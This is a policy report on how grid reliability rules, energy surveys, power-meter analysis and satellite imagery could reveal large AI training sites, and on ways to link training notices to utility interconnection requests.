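Registration would bring data centers directly under NERC's authority. NERC's first draft, from April 2026, covered any site of 20 MW or more that connected at 60 kilovolts or above and had at least 1 MW of computing. Thomas and Zhao (2026) point out in *Talk with Texas RE* that a 20 MW building would have had to register even if its computers used only 1 MW. The draft could therefore have covered a factory with a large server room.

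After comments, NERC (2026) issued a revised draft on 19 August. It applies to sites whose main purpose is computing, with a total connected load of at least 50 MW and a connection at 100 kilovolts or above. The definition of computing includes "artificial intelligence training, deployment, and delivery". Each site's owner and operator would have to register. The load threshold applies to a site's connection points combined, so a company could not avoid registering by dividing one site among several of them.

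Brinckman (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Standards*, reports the estimates behind the new 50 MW threshold. The United States is expected to have about 79,500 MW of data center load by the end of 2027, and the new threshold would capture 86 percent of it. A 75 MW threshold, like the one in Texas, would capture 80 percent. Gigawatt sites are far above both thresholds, so the choice between them matters mainly for a developer who spreads one training run over many smaller buildings.

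On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest Virginia event, FERC replaced NERC's voluntary timetable with a deadline, ordering it to file initial standards by the end of the year. FERC said it expected the registration rules by then too. The standards passed their final ballot in October, according to Patel's *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* (2026). NERC asked FERC to approve the registration categories the same month. Proposals from NERC and PJM reached FERC in November, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026). Brinckman expected FERC to approve NERC's package in early 2027.

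The table shows where each measure stood at the start of December 2026.

| Measure | Who has to act | Size of site | Is it binding? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NERC alerts, 2025 and May 2026 | Utilities, planners and grid operators | Any large computing site | They had to reply, but not to take the recommended actions |
| NERC guideline, May 2026 | Mainly utilities and grid operators | Large loads in general | No |
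| NERC registration | Data center owners and operators | 50 MW, at 100 kilovolts or above | Only after FERC approves it |
| NERC's first three standards | The same companies, plus utilities and planners | The same | Only after FERC approves them |
| PJM's proposed disconnection rules | Large computing sites in PJM | 50 MW | Only after FERC approves them |

PJM's proposal would require data centers to stay connected through ordinary voltage and frequency disturbances. New sites would have to show that they can do this before connecting, and existing ones would generally have a year to comply, according to PJM (2026). NERC's first standards contain no such requirement, but NERC plans to write one in 2027.

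### What registered sites would report

The August drafts of NERC's three standards, which Meier (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Update*, summarizes, would create several continuing duties.

Owners would give planners the data they need to simulate the site, which must include the share of the site's equipment used for computing and the settings that determine when the site disconnects from the grid. Owners would update the data at least every 13 months and after any change that the regional planner defines as significant. They would also have to show that their computer models match the installed equipment.

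Owners and operators would also supply whatever live data grid operators need, and owners would have to follow the grid operators' instructions. Recorders at the transformers would capture disturbances in enough detail for engineers to reconstruct them. The company responsible for a recorder would hand over the data on request. NERC's working group on large loads was also preparing a proposal to make sites report unexpected disconnections and investigate their causes.

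The most interesting item for an AI authority is in the simulation data, where owners would have to describe the "expected use(s) or behavior(s)" of their computing equipment. The May alert is more specific, advising planners to find out whether a site is for ordinary computing and storage, AI training, inference or cryptocurrency mining. It suggests collecting percentages if a site has several uses.

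American reliability rules are close to requiring sites to report what they compute, which SB 53 and the other state AI laws do not require. Grid engineers want to know because different kinds of computing strain the grid differently. NERC suggests that a site with several uses may need a separate set of electrical data for each. The engineering reason also gives the requirement a firm legal basis, since FERC could defend it as necessary for reliability.

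The question still has weaknesses. The alert is only advice, and the word "or" in the draft standard may let an owner describe the site's electrical behavior without naming its use. An owner who rents out the building may not know what the tenant is doing. A claim that 60 percent of a site's computing is for training is also harder for an engineer to check than the size of the site's power swings.

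A change of use could also trigger a new report. The May alert advises planners to treat a site as significantly changed if its owner repurposes it for a "significantly different application", such as when a data warehouse or cryptocurrency mine becomes an AI training site. In Texas, a mine that makes this switch could drop out of the state's register of miners, but a planner's rule based on the alert would require a new notice. An AI company might not have to report moving its chips from inference to training, because a planner might regard both as the same application.

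Most of this information would stay with planners and grid operators. NERC publishes a list of registered companies, so outsiders could learn some names, but the list would not show what each site is for and might not include the AI developer that rents the chips. The April draft covered "the end-user or the entity that hosts end-users", while the August version covers the site's owner and operator.

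### Texas surveys running sites and proposes to read their meters

In June 2025, without waiting for NERC, ERCOT asked every data center and cryptocurrency mine of 75 MW or more, including those already running, to complete an earlier version of its technical survey.

The consequences of not answering depended on whether the site already had power. A new site had to complete the survey before ERCOT would let it connect. For a running site, the local utility had to collect the answers by 31 August, and ERCOT warned only that late answers might force it to make conservative assumptions about how the site would behave in a disturbance. Those assumptions could lead to restrictions on the site, but that is a much milder threat than refusing to connect it. The approach also works only where a cautious guess can adequately replace an answer. ERCOT can assume, for example, that a data center will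 disconnect when the voltage dips. An AI authority could not usefully assume that every site that didn't answer was training a dangerous model.

ERCOT had good reason to re-examine sites that were already running. In recent disturbances, many had behaved differently from the computer models their owners had supplied. The owners may not have meant to mislead anyone, since a data center contains equipment from many suppliers and a technician can change a protection setting without considering the effect on the grid. But the mismatch shows that even technical data prepared for engineers can contain errors that go unnoticed until the data is tested.

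By July 2026 ERCOT was assessing existing sites across its whole system. According to Henry's *Large Load Development*, ERCOT was looking for areas where a single disturbance could cause a loss of more than 3,200 MW, so that operators could take precautions.

Also in July 2026, a proposal in Texas would have given ERCOT billing-quality meter data for each large load. ERCOT already requires live measurements, which help operators balance the grid. Billing-quality data is more useful as a lasting record because the utility and the customer both depend on its accuracy. With a separate record for each site, ERCOT could compare actual demand with the developer's schedule and see, for example, that a site approved for 1,000 MW had stayed at 200 MW for a year, or that a supposedly finished site was still growing.

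A meter at the grid connection misses any power the site generates itself, so a complete record would need a second meter on the site's own generators. Neither meter would measure computing, although the pattern of power demand may offer clues about training.

### The federal survey that a court stopped

A statistics agency can survey companies directly, so it can reach sites that grid rules miss. EIA, the federal energy statistics agency, tried this with cryptocurrency miners in January 2024. The White House budget office gave it emergency approval for a compulsory monthly survey that would run for six months. EIA argued that a rising Bitcoin price would encourage more mining while winter weather was straining the grid.

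The mining company Riot Platforms and a trade group, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued in federal court in Texas in February. They objected mainly to the emergency procedure. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency normally has to publish its plan before surveying companies and take comments for 60 days, then for another 30. It can skip these steps only in limited circumstances, such as when the delay would probably harm the public.

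Judge Alan Albright temporarily blocked the survey, finding that the miners were likely to win because EIA had not shown a real emergency. EIA settled about a week later. It agreed to destroy the answers it had already received, to pay about $2,200 of the plaintiffs' costs, and to use the ordinary procedure if it tried again.

The court never ruled that EIA lacked the power to survey computing companies, though the case is sometimes taken as a warning against doing so. EIA lost because it tried to save a few months. An AI authority could avoid the same problem by starting its survey before it urgently needs the answers.

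EIA was more cautious with data centers. In 2026 it began voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington State and northern Virginia, and said it intended to follow them with a compulsory national survey. A pilot like this is a sensible way to find out whether companies understand the questions and have the figures, but it is unreliable for finding sites because a company that wants to keep a project quiet can decline to reply. Texas had already had trouble getting replies in the spring, when most data center operators ignored the state's survey about water and power.

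### The European database

The European Union has the broadest reporting duty of this kind. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive covers data centers whose computing equipment needs at least 500 kilowatts, which is one two-thousandth of a gigawatt and about what five racks of modern AI chips use. Sites that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt.

A regulation of 2024, Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, sets out what operators have to report. They give the site's name, location, owner and operator, and state whether it serves one company or rents space to others. They also report:

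- the power that the computing equipment needs, and the energy the whole site used in the year
- floor area, water use and cooling
- renewable energy, and waste heat that someone else reuses
- the capacity of the servers and storage, and the data traffic in and out.

Server capacity is the closest of these to computing power, but the regulation measures it with a test for ordinary servers, so it is a poor guide to the number of AI chips. Operators do not have to report whether a site trains models.

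The first reports were due in September 2024. Since 2025, they have been due every May and cover the previous calendar year. A site that opened in January 2027 would therefore first file a full year's figures in May 2028, 16 months after opening. Such a report can be used to check earlier notices, but it comes too late to give warning.

The public sees only totals and averages for each country and for the EU as a whole, because the regulation keeps figures for individual sites confidential. Governments and the European Commission can see more, so an AI authority inside the Commission would have an advantage over a researcher if the law let it use data collected for energy policy.

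Only a little over a third of the data centers required to report did so in the first round. A hospital's server room and a very large cloud site each count as one data center in that figure, so the database may still cover most of the largest sites if most of the missing operators ran small ones. Outsiders cannot check this from national totals.

### Coverage, confidentiality and penalties

The table compares the NERC plan with the two statistical programs.

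| | NERC's proposed rules | EIA's 2026 pilots | EU database |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Grid-connected sites of 50 MW or more, with an estimated 86 percent of US data center load | Data centers in the pilot areas | Sites with 500 kilowatts or more of computing equipment |
| Compliance | Not yet in force | Voluntary | A little over a third in the first round |
| Who sees a site's answers | Planners and grid operators | EIA | National governments and the Commission |
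| Penalty for silence | Potentially more than $1 million a day for each violation | None | Each country sets its own |
| Is the site's use reported? | Possibly, as "use(s) or behavior(s)" | Not the main purpose | No |

The European threshold is a hundred times lower than NERC's, but the lower threshold does little to help find gigawatt sites. It adds thousands of small operators, many of whom may not know they have to report, and officials must spend time chasing them. With a higher threshold, officials would have a shorter list, which they could check against satellite images and utility records to find out who had failed to report.

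NERC's penalties are also the only ones in the table that might worry a large AI company. At $1 million a day, a violation lasting a year would cost $365 million, though that is only about 1 percent of the estimated cost of the Abilene site. NERC and its regional bodies also have staff who audit compliance, whereas a statistical agency mostly relies on companies to fill in the form.

One advantage of the statistical programs is that an agency can survey a site whether or not it uses the grid. NERC's definition requires a connection to the high-voltage system, so a fully isolated gigawatt site would not have to register. The EU threshold depends on the site's computing equipment rather than its power source, so the same site in Europe would have to report.

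## What a site's power demand reveals about AI training

A site's peak power demand limits how much computing it can do, and therefore how fast its operator could train a model of a given size. Peak demand does not show whether anyone is training a model there. An investigator would need to measure power much more often than utilities do for billing to detect training, and researchers have so far tested this method only on single chips and in simulations.

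### From megawatts to training time

The estimate takes three steps:

1. Number of chips = site power ÷ power per chip.
2. Computing rate = number of chips × peak rate per chip × utilization, which is the share of the peak rate that goes into useful training.
3. Training time = operations in the training run ÷ computing rate.

The power per chip has to include each chip's share of the power used by everything else in the building. Nvidia says an H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. But its datasheet for a server with eight H100s lists a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip, because the server also contains ordinary processors, memory and networking. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds 14 percent for other computing equipment, then 20 percent for cooling and other overhead at companies such as Google and Amazon, or 40 percent elsewhere. The total is between 1.7 and 2.0 kilowatts per chip.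 Dividing a site's power by 700 watts would give at least two and a half times as many chips as the site could run.

Utilization is well below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. Most large training runs reach 35 to 45 percent, according to Lambda's *Reproducible MFU optimization techniques*. Lambda rents out AI chips and was advertising its own results of over 60 percent, so it had a reason to understate the usual figure.

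Nvidia's own results are in the same region, though. Nvidia reports that 256 of its GB300 chips each performed 1,648 trillion operations per second while training a large model. That is about a third of their peak rate, if they used 8-bit numbers. (Chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers. The peak that Nvidia advertises is twice as high as the one used here, because it assumes a shortcut that leading developers rarely use in training.)

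Nvidia says that a 100 MW site can hold 40,000 of its Rubin chips, its newest in 2026, which works out to 2.5 kilowatts per chip. Each chip performs up to 4 × 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. A gigawatt site could therefore hold 400,000 chips with a combined peak of 1.6 × 10^21 operations per second. At 40 percent utilization, they would perform 6.4 × 10^20 operations per second and reach 10^26 operations, California's threshold for regulating a model, in about 156,000 seconds, or 1.8 days.

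Epoch AI believes most leading developers now train with 8-bit numbers, which the Rubin handles more than four times as fast. The table gives both cases.

| Site power | Rubin chips | Time to 10^26 operations, 16-bit | Time to 10^26 operations, 8-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 MW | 400,000 | 1.8 days | 10 hours |
| 100 MW | 40,000 | 18 days | 4 days |
| 20 MW | 8,000 | 90 days | 21 days |
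| 5 MW | 2,000 | 362 days | 83 days |

These times assume that every chip works on the same training run. The 8-bit column is probably optimistic, since it takes time to optimize software for a new chip. In earlier tests on the GB200, the predecessor of the GB300, Nvidia got only 606 trillion operations per second from each chip. If utilization were 20 percent instead of 40, all the times would double.

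Even so, a site far smaller than a gigawatt can pass the legal threshold in a practical amount of time. Rahman estimates that a training run today should last no more than about four and a half months. A developer planning a longer run would do better to start later, with better chips, better algorithms and more money. A 20 MW site could finish within that limit in either number format. A 5 MW site could do so with 8-bit numbers, and it would fall below the 20, 50 and 75 MW cut-offs in American grid rules and proposals. Epoch AI puts the typical cost at $30 billion per gigawatt, so a 5 MW site would cost about $150 million, which many companies could afford.

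A government that asked only about gigawatt sites would therefore miss most of the sites where someone could train a model covered by California's law, but it would find out about those capable of far larger runs. In 90 days, the gigawatt site in the example could perform between 5 × 10^27 and 2 × 10^28 operations, roughly 50 to 220 times California's threshold.

### Why a power threshold goes out of date

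Executive Order 14110 required companies to report computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second. If an official converted this threshold to megawatts so that utilities could apply it, the result would depend on the chip. In the table below, the figures for the first two chips combine the power of an eight-chip server with Epoch AI's overheads for a company like Google. Nvidia puts the server's power at about 14 kilowatts for Blackwell Ultra, the GB300's generation. The Rubin figures use Nvidia's estimate for a whole site.

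| Chip, oldest first | Site power for 10^20 operations per second, 16-bit | Site power, 8-bit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 176 MW | 88 MW |
| Blackwell Ultra | 96 MW | 48 MW |
| Rubin | 63 MW | 14 MW |

With H100 chips and 8-bit numbers, a cluster at the order's threshold would have fallen under Texas's 75 MW rule. With Rubin chips it would need less than a fifth of that power, so it would fall below even the 20 MW line in the 2025 federal proposal. A 75 MW cutoff chosen in the days of the H100 as a rough match for the order would now exempt clusters with up to five times the order's threshold computing rate.

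As chips improve, a threshold of 10^20 operations per second covers smaller and cheaper sites every year, so officials eventually have to deal with too many companies. A threshold in megawatts continues to cover about the same kind of site, but the sites below it become more powerful each year.

A site's computing power can also grow much faster than its electricity use. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that this Nebraska data center had the computing power of 199,000 H100s in September 2026, on 237 MW of IT power. It projects the equivalent of 904,000 H100s on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028, which would be 4.5 times the computing power on 1.7 times the electricity. An operator that replaced old chips with new ones within its existing power limit might never have to file another interconnection request.

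### The rhythm of synchronized training

The conversion from megawatts to computing works equally well whether a site trains models or uses them to answer customers' questions. But the two kinds of work use power in different patterns from one second to the next.

Developers divide a large training run among thousands of chips that work in step. The chips use a lot of power while they calculate how the AI model should change, then less while they exchange results and wait for the slowest chip. This cycle repeats about once a second. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) presents a mathematical model of the cycle, based on published measurements, to study its effects on the grid. In that model, calculation takes up 55 to 80 percent of each cycle, and power falls by about 30 percent during the exchange.

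Because the chips' power draw rises and falls together, their swings add up. Ten thousand chips in step produce a swing 10,000 times as large as one chip's. If the chips fluctuated independently, their swings would mostly cancel out, and the combined swing would be only about 100 times as large as one chip's. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) explains that the same sudden change reaches the building's power equipment, the substation and the grid connection. If the computers at a gigawatt site drew 750 MW and their draw fell by 30 percent, the site's demand would drop by 225 MW and recover about once a second.

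Servers running inference do not all raise and lower their power use together, as they do in training. Operators usually spread inference over smaller groups of synchronized servers, so the power swings are smaller, according to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026). Customers' requests also arrive at irregular times, and the mix of requests each server handles changes constantly.

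Grid engineers want to limit the swings because they can set off larger oscillations in the power system. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a review of the research, reports that the utility Southern Company limits a site's swings to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles per second. A gigawatt training site would have to smooth out most of its 225 MW swing to comply. A meter at the grid connection would then record much less of the rhythm, so an investigator might have to ask for a meter closer to the computers.

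### Looking for the rhythm with a power meter

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported finding no published study of how often power-based detection would mistake other work for training. Two studies have since begun to address this question.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a current probe on a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded its power 10 million times a second while it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software sorted the 930 five-second samples into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including for models that were new to it. This is strong evidence that training has a recognizable effect on a chip's power use. But an inspector would need to enter the building and attach a probe to a chip, and much of the fine detail would never reach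 a meter outside. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, a chip can change its power within microseconds, while the power supplies limit changes across the whole site to a timescale of about 50 milliseconds.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether a single meter for a whole site would be enough to detect training. They had no measurements from a real AI site, so they simulated the power data, using Ko and Zhu's model for training and one of their own for inference. In their standard setup, one main job, either a large training run or inference, used 90 percent of the AI computing power. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, which adjust finished models, shared the rest. The software had to identify whether the main job was training or inference.

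The difficulty is that the rhythm drifts. A hot chip or a congested network link can slow every step for minutes or hours, so software that looks for a steady beat can lose it. Kimpson and colleagues adapted a method that researchers developed for sonar and also use to search for gravitational waves:

1. The software cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds.
2. For each piece, it calculates how strong the swings are at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, compared with the typical strength in that range.
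3. It looks for the path through the pieces that follows the strongest frequencies, with a penalty for every jump from one frequency to another.
4. If the best path scores high enough, it reports training.

A slowly drifting beat gets a high score because the path can bend to follow it. Inference also produces strong swings, but they don't follow a continuous path.

When the operator did not try to hide large training runs, the software detected at least 96 percent of them. It raised a false alarm in 1 percent of the recordings that contained no such run. A simpler test for a fixed beat detected 98 percent of the runs when the rhythm was steady but only 23 percent when it drifted moderately. Concealment can lower the detection rate, but the most effective methods made training much less efficient, and a day of monitoring still detected at least 87 percent of the runs that used them.

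If 1 percent of five-minute recordings gave a false alarm, an honest site would set off about three a day, because a day contains 288 recordings. Investigators would therefore have to combine many recordings before acting. Kimpson and colleagues did this with a statistical test designed to give a false alarm at no more than one honest site in a thousand, however long the monitoring lasts. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the test gave three false alarms. At the intended rate, an authority watching 100 honest sites would have about a 10 percent chance of wrongly flagging at least one.

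All these rates depend on how closely the simulation resembles a real site. Ko and Zhu could compare their model only loosely with actual power records, because companies keep detailed measurements secret. Kimpson and colleagues have not checked their inference model, which the false-alarm rate depends on, against measurements. They acknowledge that some honest work might look like training, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight or running a group of servers that only read customers' prompts. Hardware can also cause regular power swings. On one real chip, they found that power management produced a cycle that repeated 0.31 to 0.45 times per second.

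The next step is therefore to measure real sites, including ones that really do run inference but on unusual schedules. An authority would need the operators' cooperation to install the meters and to learn what the computers were doing at the time.

### Why billing data is not enough

In the simulations, the meter had to take at least two readings per second, each averaging the power over no more than half a second. Detection fell to about a third when the meter took only one reading per second, or when each reading covered a full second. At one reading every two seconds, the software did no better than chance. Meters that filter out fast changes before recording would need about three and a half readings per second.

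Billing meters are far slower, commonly recording one total every 15 minutes to an hour for large customers. A training run completes about 900 cycles in 15 minutes, and no software can recover their rhythm from a single total. Live measurements for grid operators would also be too slow if they arrived every few seconds.

The hardware for faster readings is fairly ordinary, however. The Southwest Power Pool already requires utilities to install devices that record very rapid changes at large new sites, and NERC has proposed recorders for data centers. Both kinds of device might be fast enough, but they would be useful only if they stored data continuously instead of just during disturbances, and if an AI authority could access it.

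Billing data still shows when a site starts up, how fast it grows and whether it uses power steadily day and night. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of ways to enforce an international AI agreement, explains that most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while data centers don't. Smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also keep drawing power overnight. The review cites an official count of 137 American cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 MW. A steady load therefore only narrows the possibilities, but the interconnection file or a site visit would usually identify the industry.

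### Training spread over several sites

A developer could also divide one training run among sites that each look too small to matter. This normally works badly because the chips must exchange large amounts of data at every step, and long-distance connections are slow. But newer methods make these exchanges less frequent, and Rahman has modeled how far a developer could get with them.

Rahman assumed an extreme case in which every site stayed within the limit of 16 H100 chips that Scher and colleagues proposed for unmonitored hardware, communicated over an ordinary internet connection, and had up to about two years to finish. The hardware needed to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would cost about $31 million. Reaching California's threshold of 10^26 would require $3.8 billion of hardware, more than 120 times as much for ten times the computing, because training becomes less efficient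 as the number of small sites grows.

These figures rely heavily on extrapolation. The largest published training run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about 1/200 of California's threshold, and Rahman calibrated much of the model on even smaller experiments. Rahman considers the basic finding solid but the exact numbers very uncertain beyond 10^26 operations. The model also assumes that the developer has enough good training data.

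The extreme case matters less than it seems for power rules, because their thresholds are far above the power that 16 chips use. A site just under 75 MW could hold about 30,000 Rubin chips and, using 8-bit numbers, exceed California's compute threshold alone in under a week. A developer who wanted to stay out of the grid records could build one such medium-sized site for far less than $3.8 billion, so it would have little reason to scatter the training run over thousands of tiny sites.

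A developer who wants to rival the largest models has more reason to split training across smaller sites. Fourteen sites just below 75 MW would have as much power as a gigawatt site, though they would train less efficiently. None of them would count as a large load in Texas, and their separate utility files might contain nothing linking them.

Some developers might link very large sites too, because no single place can supply enough power. Rahman describes an example from the researchers Sevilla and Troynikov in which 23 data centers, connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber-optic cable, together draw 10 GW. The sites would average more than 400 MW each, so every one would still show up in power records. An authority that looked at each file separately would find 23 large sites but not realize that together they formed a training cluster ten times the size of any in operation in late 2026.

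Rahman doubts that governments could reliably use internet traffic to detect training spread across many small sites, and puts more hope in chip registries, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. A registry is particularly useful because spreading training across sites wastes computing power, so a developer has to buy more chips than it would for a single site.

### Small sites and satellite images

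Satellite images offer a way to check power records without asking the utility or the operator. Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building, a row of backup generators, and a substation. It then works backward from the cooling equipment to the site's power:

- IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for heat from other equipment
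- total site power = IT power × 1.2 or 1.4, the same overheads as before

Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at one Google building in Omaha and measured the fans at 5.5 meters across. Its formula gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit document implied. But its first estimate for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin was 1.5 GW, which is impossible for a building of that size, because Epoch AI had mistaken another type of equipment for cooling towers. The formula also does not work for Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that Epoch AI has published its method but not the details of how to analyze the images, which makes it harder for others to repeat the work.

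Satellite estimates are most useful when they differ from utility records. If a site has a 100 MW grid connection but enough cooling for 500 MW, it probably makes its own power or plans to expand. If a developer has told the utility to expect 500 MW this year but the land is still a field, the schedule is wrong. Satellite images also show roughly how far construction has progressed, and low-resolution ones are free and taken often. Satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside are working, although Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to check whether a site has started up.

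Private researchers still miss much of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of it on 3 December 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Many of the missing sites are under 100 MW. The database also covers mainly the United States. In some countries, including China, operators often enclose their substations in buildings, out of view.

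Smaller sites are harder to spot. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images can reliably identify sites above about 10 MW, enough power for about 10,000 H100 chips. They base this on a test of Joshua Clymer's image classifier, which identified every site above 10 MW and missed all four below. At 1 MW, a data center uses the same sort of cooling units as a hospital or hotel. At 0.1 MW, it fits in a 12-meter shipping container, and Koopmanschap and Barten find no distinctive signature from outside. Its power demand doesn't stand out either, since millions of ordinary businesses use about as much.

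They caution that the 10 MW figure rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Their estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Active concealment could keep larger sites from being detected, though they think hiding a site with 100,000 H100s, or about 100 MW, would be difficult.

Few sites that could exceed California's threshold would be too small for satellites to find. With Rubin chips and 8-bit numbers, a site needs about 3 MW to reach 10^26 operations within Rahman's limit of four and a half months, so satellites could miss a site between 3 and 10 MW that exceeds the threshold. This range will widen as chips improve, because future chips will need less power and cooling for the same work.

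### Large sites, training runs and dangerous models

A gigawatt site is not necessarily a gigawatt training cluster. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart as one data center and notes that they may not be networked together. It also marks the user of the Omaha data center as "speculative", even though Google owns the chips there.

A power meter fast enough to pick up the rhythm of training could provide evidence of a training run, but not of its size or operator. If the rules at a site allowed small training runs and fine-tuning, investigators would have to work out which job the meter had detected. Measuring total energy use would not be enough to determine the run's size. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power measurements alone constrain the amount of computing only weakly, because the energy a chip needs for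 each operation varies.

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated only training in which all the chips repeat the same short cycle. They did not test reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily and in which a model produces many answers and learns from the better ones. Producing the answers is inference, so much of the power use might look like inference too.

Whether a model is dangerous depends on what it has learned, which can't be determined from its power use. Training a model to predict the weather could use the same chips for the same length of time, and draw power in the same pattern, as training one to write computer viruses. Size is a crude sign of danger even for general-purpose models, and a much poorer one for specialized models.

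Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. At 40 percent utilization, 40 Rubin chips could perform that many 8-bit operations in about four days. They would draw around 100 kilowatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten find nothing distinctive to detect from outside a site of that size.

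## How a notice about AI training could be attached to the power process

A government can't learn from a power meter whose model a site is training, so someone has to report it. The notice could be attached to the power process in at least four ways: a question on the interconnection form, a duty on utilities to forward large computing requests, a separate registry checked against power records, or a rule that sites must register before they are connected. Only the registry closely resembles a published research proposal. The other three are this report's own analysis, though bills in Congress contain pieces of each. All four need an AI authority to receive the notices. No American office has that job now, but a law could give it to an existing one, as Executive Order 14110 gave it to the Commerce Department.

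### A 1.2-gigawatt campus

Suppose a developer plans a campus with a peak demand of 1,200 MW in a county that has zoning, in a state that PJM serves. The campus will take 900 MW from the grid and generate 300 MW with its own gas turbines. The developer has no tenant yet and applies for everything through a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name.

- January 2027: the subsidiary takes an option on the land.
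- March 2027: it asks the utility for 900 MW.
- September 2027: the county advertises a rezoning hearing.
- January 2028: the subsidiary applies for an air permit for the turbines.
- June 2028: construction starts.
- March 2029: an AI company leases the whole campus.
- June 2029: the tenant orders its chips.
- January 2030: the first 200 MW starts up.
- July 2030: the tenant begins a large training run.
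- January 2031: the campus reaches 1,200 MW, and the tenant releases the new model.

The dates are invented, but developers often look for land and power before they have a tenant. The utility has a request for 900 MW and the air regulator has an application for 300 MW, so there may be no file that shows a 1,200 MW site.

If the tenant used Nvidia's Rubin chips, the 200 MW first phase could power about 80,000 of them. At 40 percent utilization with 16-bit numbers, they could reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about nine days. A rule that applied only once the campus reached a gigawatt would therefore come a year too late.

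### A question on the interconnection form

In the simplest design, the developer's application for power in March 2027 also asks whether the site is for computing, whether anyone plans to train a model there above the legal threshold, and who will use the chips. The developer may answer "not yet known", but must replace that answer when it signs a tenant, and in any case before the site first receives power. The utility checks only that every question has an answer, then passes the form to the grid operator.

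Nobody appears to have proposed using the power process to notify an AI authority about training. NERC's May 2026 alert comes close, since it advises grid planners to find out how much of a site is for training. Maksimov wants data centers to report training and inference separately, but to EIA and after they open.

A state utility commission could probably order the utilities it regulates to add the questions. City-owned utilities and cooperatives are often outside its control, so covering them might require a state law. At the federal level, Willkie reads FERC's June 2026 orders as claiming exclusive authority over how grid operators study requests for transmission service on behalf of large loads. FERC could use that authority to ask whether a site will train models, because training causes power swings. The tenant's name doesn't obviously affect the grid, so FERC would probably need a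 new law to demand it.

FERC's route would also leave gaps. The six grid operators that received the orders serve nearly two-thirds of the country's load, according to Willkie, so a rule covering only those operators would leave out the rest. In California, the utilities manage these connections, so a new question on the grid operator's forms would not cover those connections.

The greater weakness is that the answers stay with the utility and the grid operator, where no AI official sees them.

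### Forwarding by the utility

Under the second design, the utility sends the AI authority a copy of every computing request above 50 MW within 30 days. The copy includes the applicant's name, the location, the megawatts and the schedule. The utility sends another notice if the developer signs a connection agreement, changes the schedule or withdraws.

This would need a statute, because utilities usually promise to keep applications confidential. U.S. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has drafted much of the necessary language in the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*. The bill would make nondisclosure agreements unenforceable where they block a required disclosure, override state contract law on this point, and protect utilities from being sued for complying. It would also let the Energy Department and EPA ask utilities for information that data center operators have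 to disclose. But the agencies would have to ask first, so they would need to know about a campus already or send every utility the same broad request.

Cloud computing offers a precedent for having suppliers report on their customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that Executive Order 14110 was based on the assumption that cloud companies could identify and report relevant training. These companies already record which chips each customer uses and for how long. The paper also describes a suggestion by Egan and Heim that cloud companies add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

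A utility has no such records, but it would hear about the campus in March 2027, almost three years before any chips were running there. A cloud company could count chip-hours only from 2030. An authority would want both kinds of report because they are useful at different times.

### A registry checked against power records

In the third design, the developer and the tenant report directly to the AI authority, which uses power records to catch anyone who doesn't. It would work like this:

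1. The developer registers the site, its total planned power and its ultimate owner within 30 days of applying for either grid power or an air permit.
2. The tenant adds its own name, its chips and any very large training run it plans.
3. Every quarter, the authority compares the registry with utilities' lists of large requests and with new air permit applications.
4. Once the site is running, the authority compares the registered chips with metered demand, including the output of the turbines.

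Suppose the tenant registers 200,000 Rubin chips and the campus draws 1,200 MW. At Nvidia's planning figure of 2.5 kilowatts per chip, those chips would draw only 500 MW, so an official would have good reason to ask about the other 700 MW. The explanation may be innocent, such as older, less efficient chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for international AI agreements. Seven included a registry of chip locations, and five of those also included power monitoring. Scher and colleagues propose that national authorities check declared clusters against chipmakers' sales records. They note that governments could share electricity data more easily than other intelligence because it is generally less sensitive. These proposals mostly register existing chips. Registering a campus before it has any chips, and checking it against interconnection requests, would extend them.

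Several bills in Congress would create part of such a registry for energy or environmental reasons:

- Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer would require AI data centers above 50 MW to report their environmental footprint to EPA every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).
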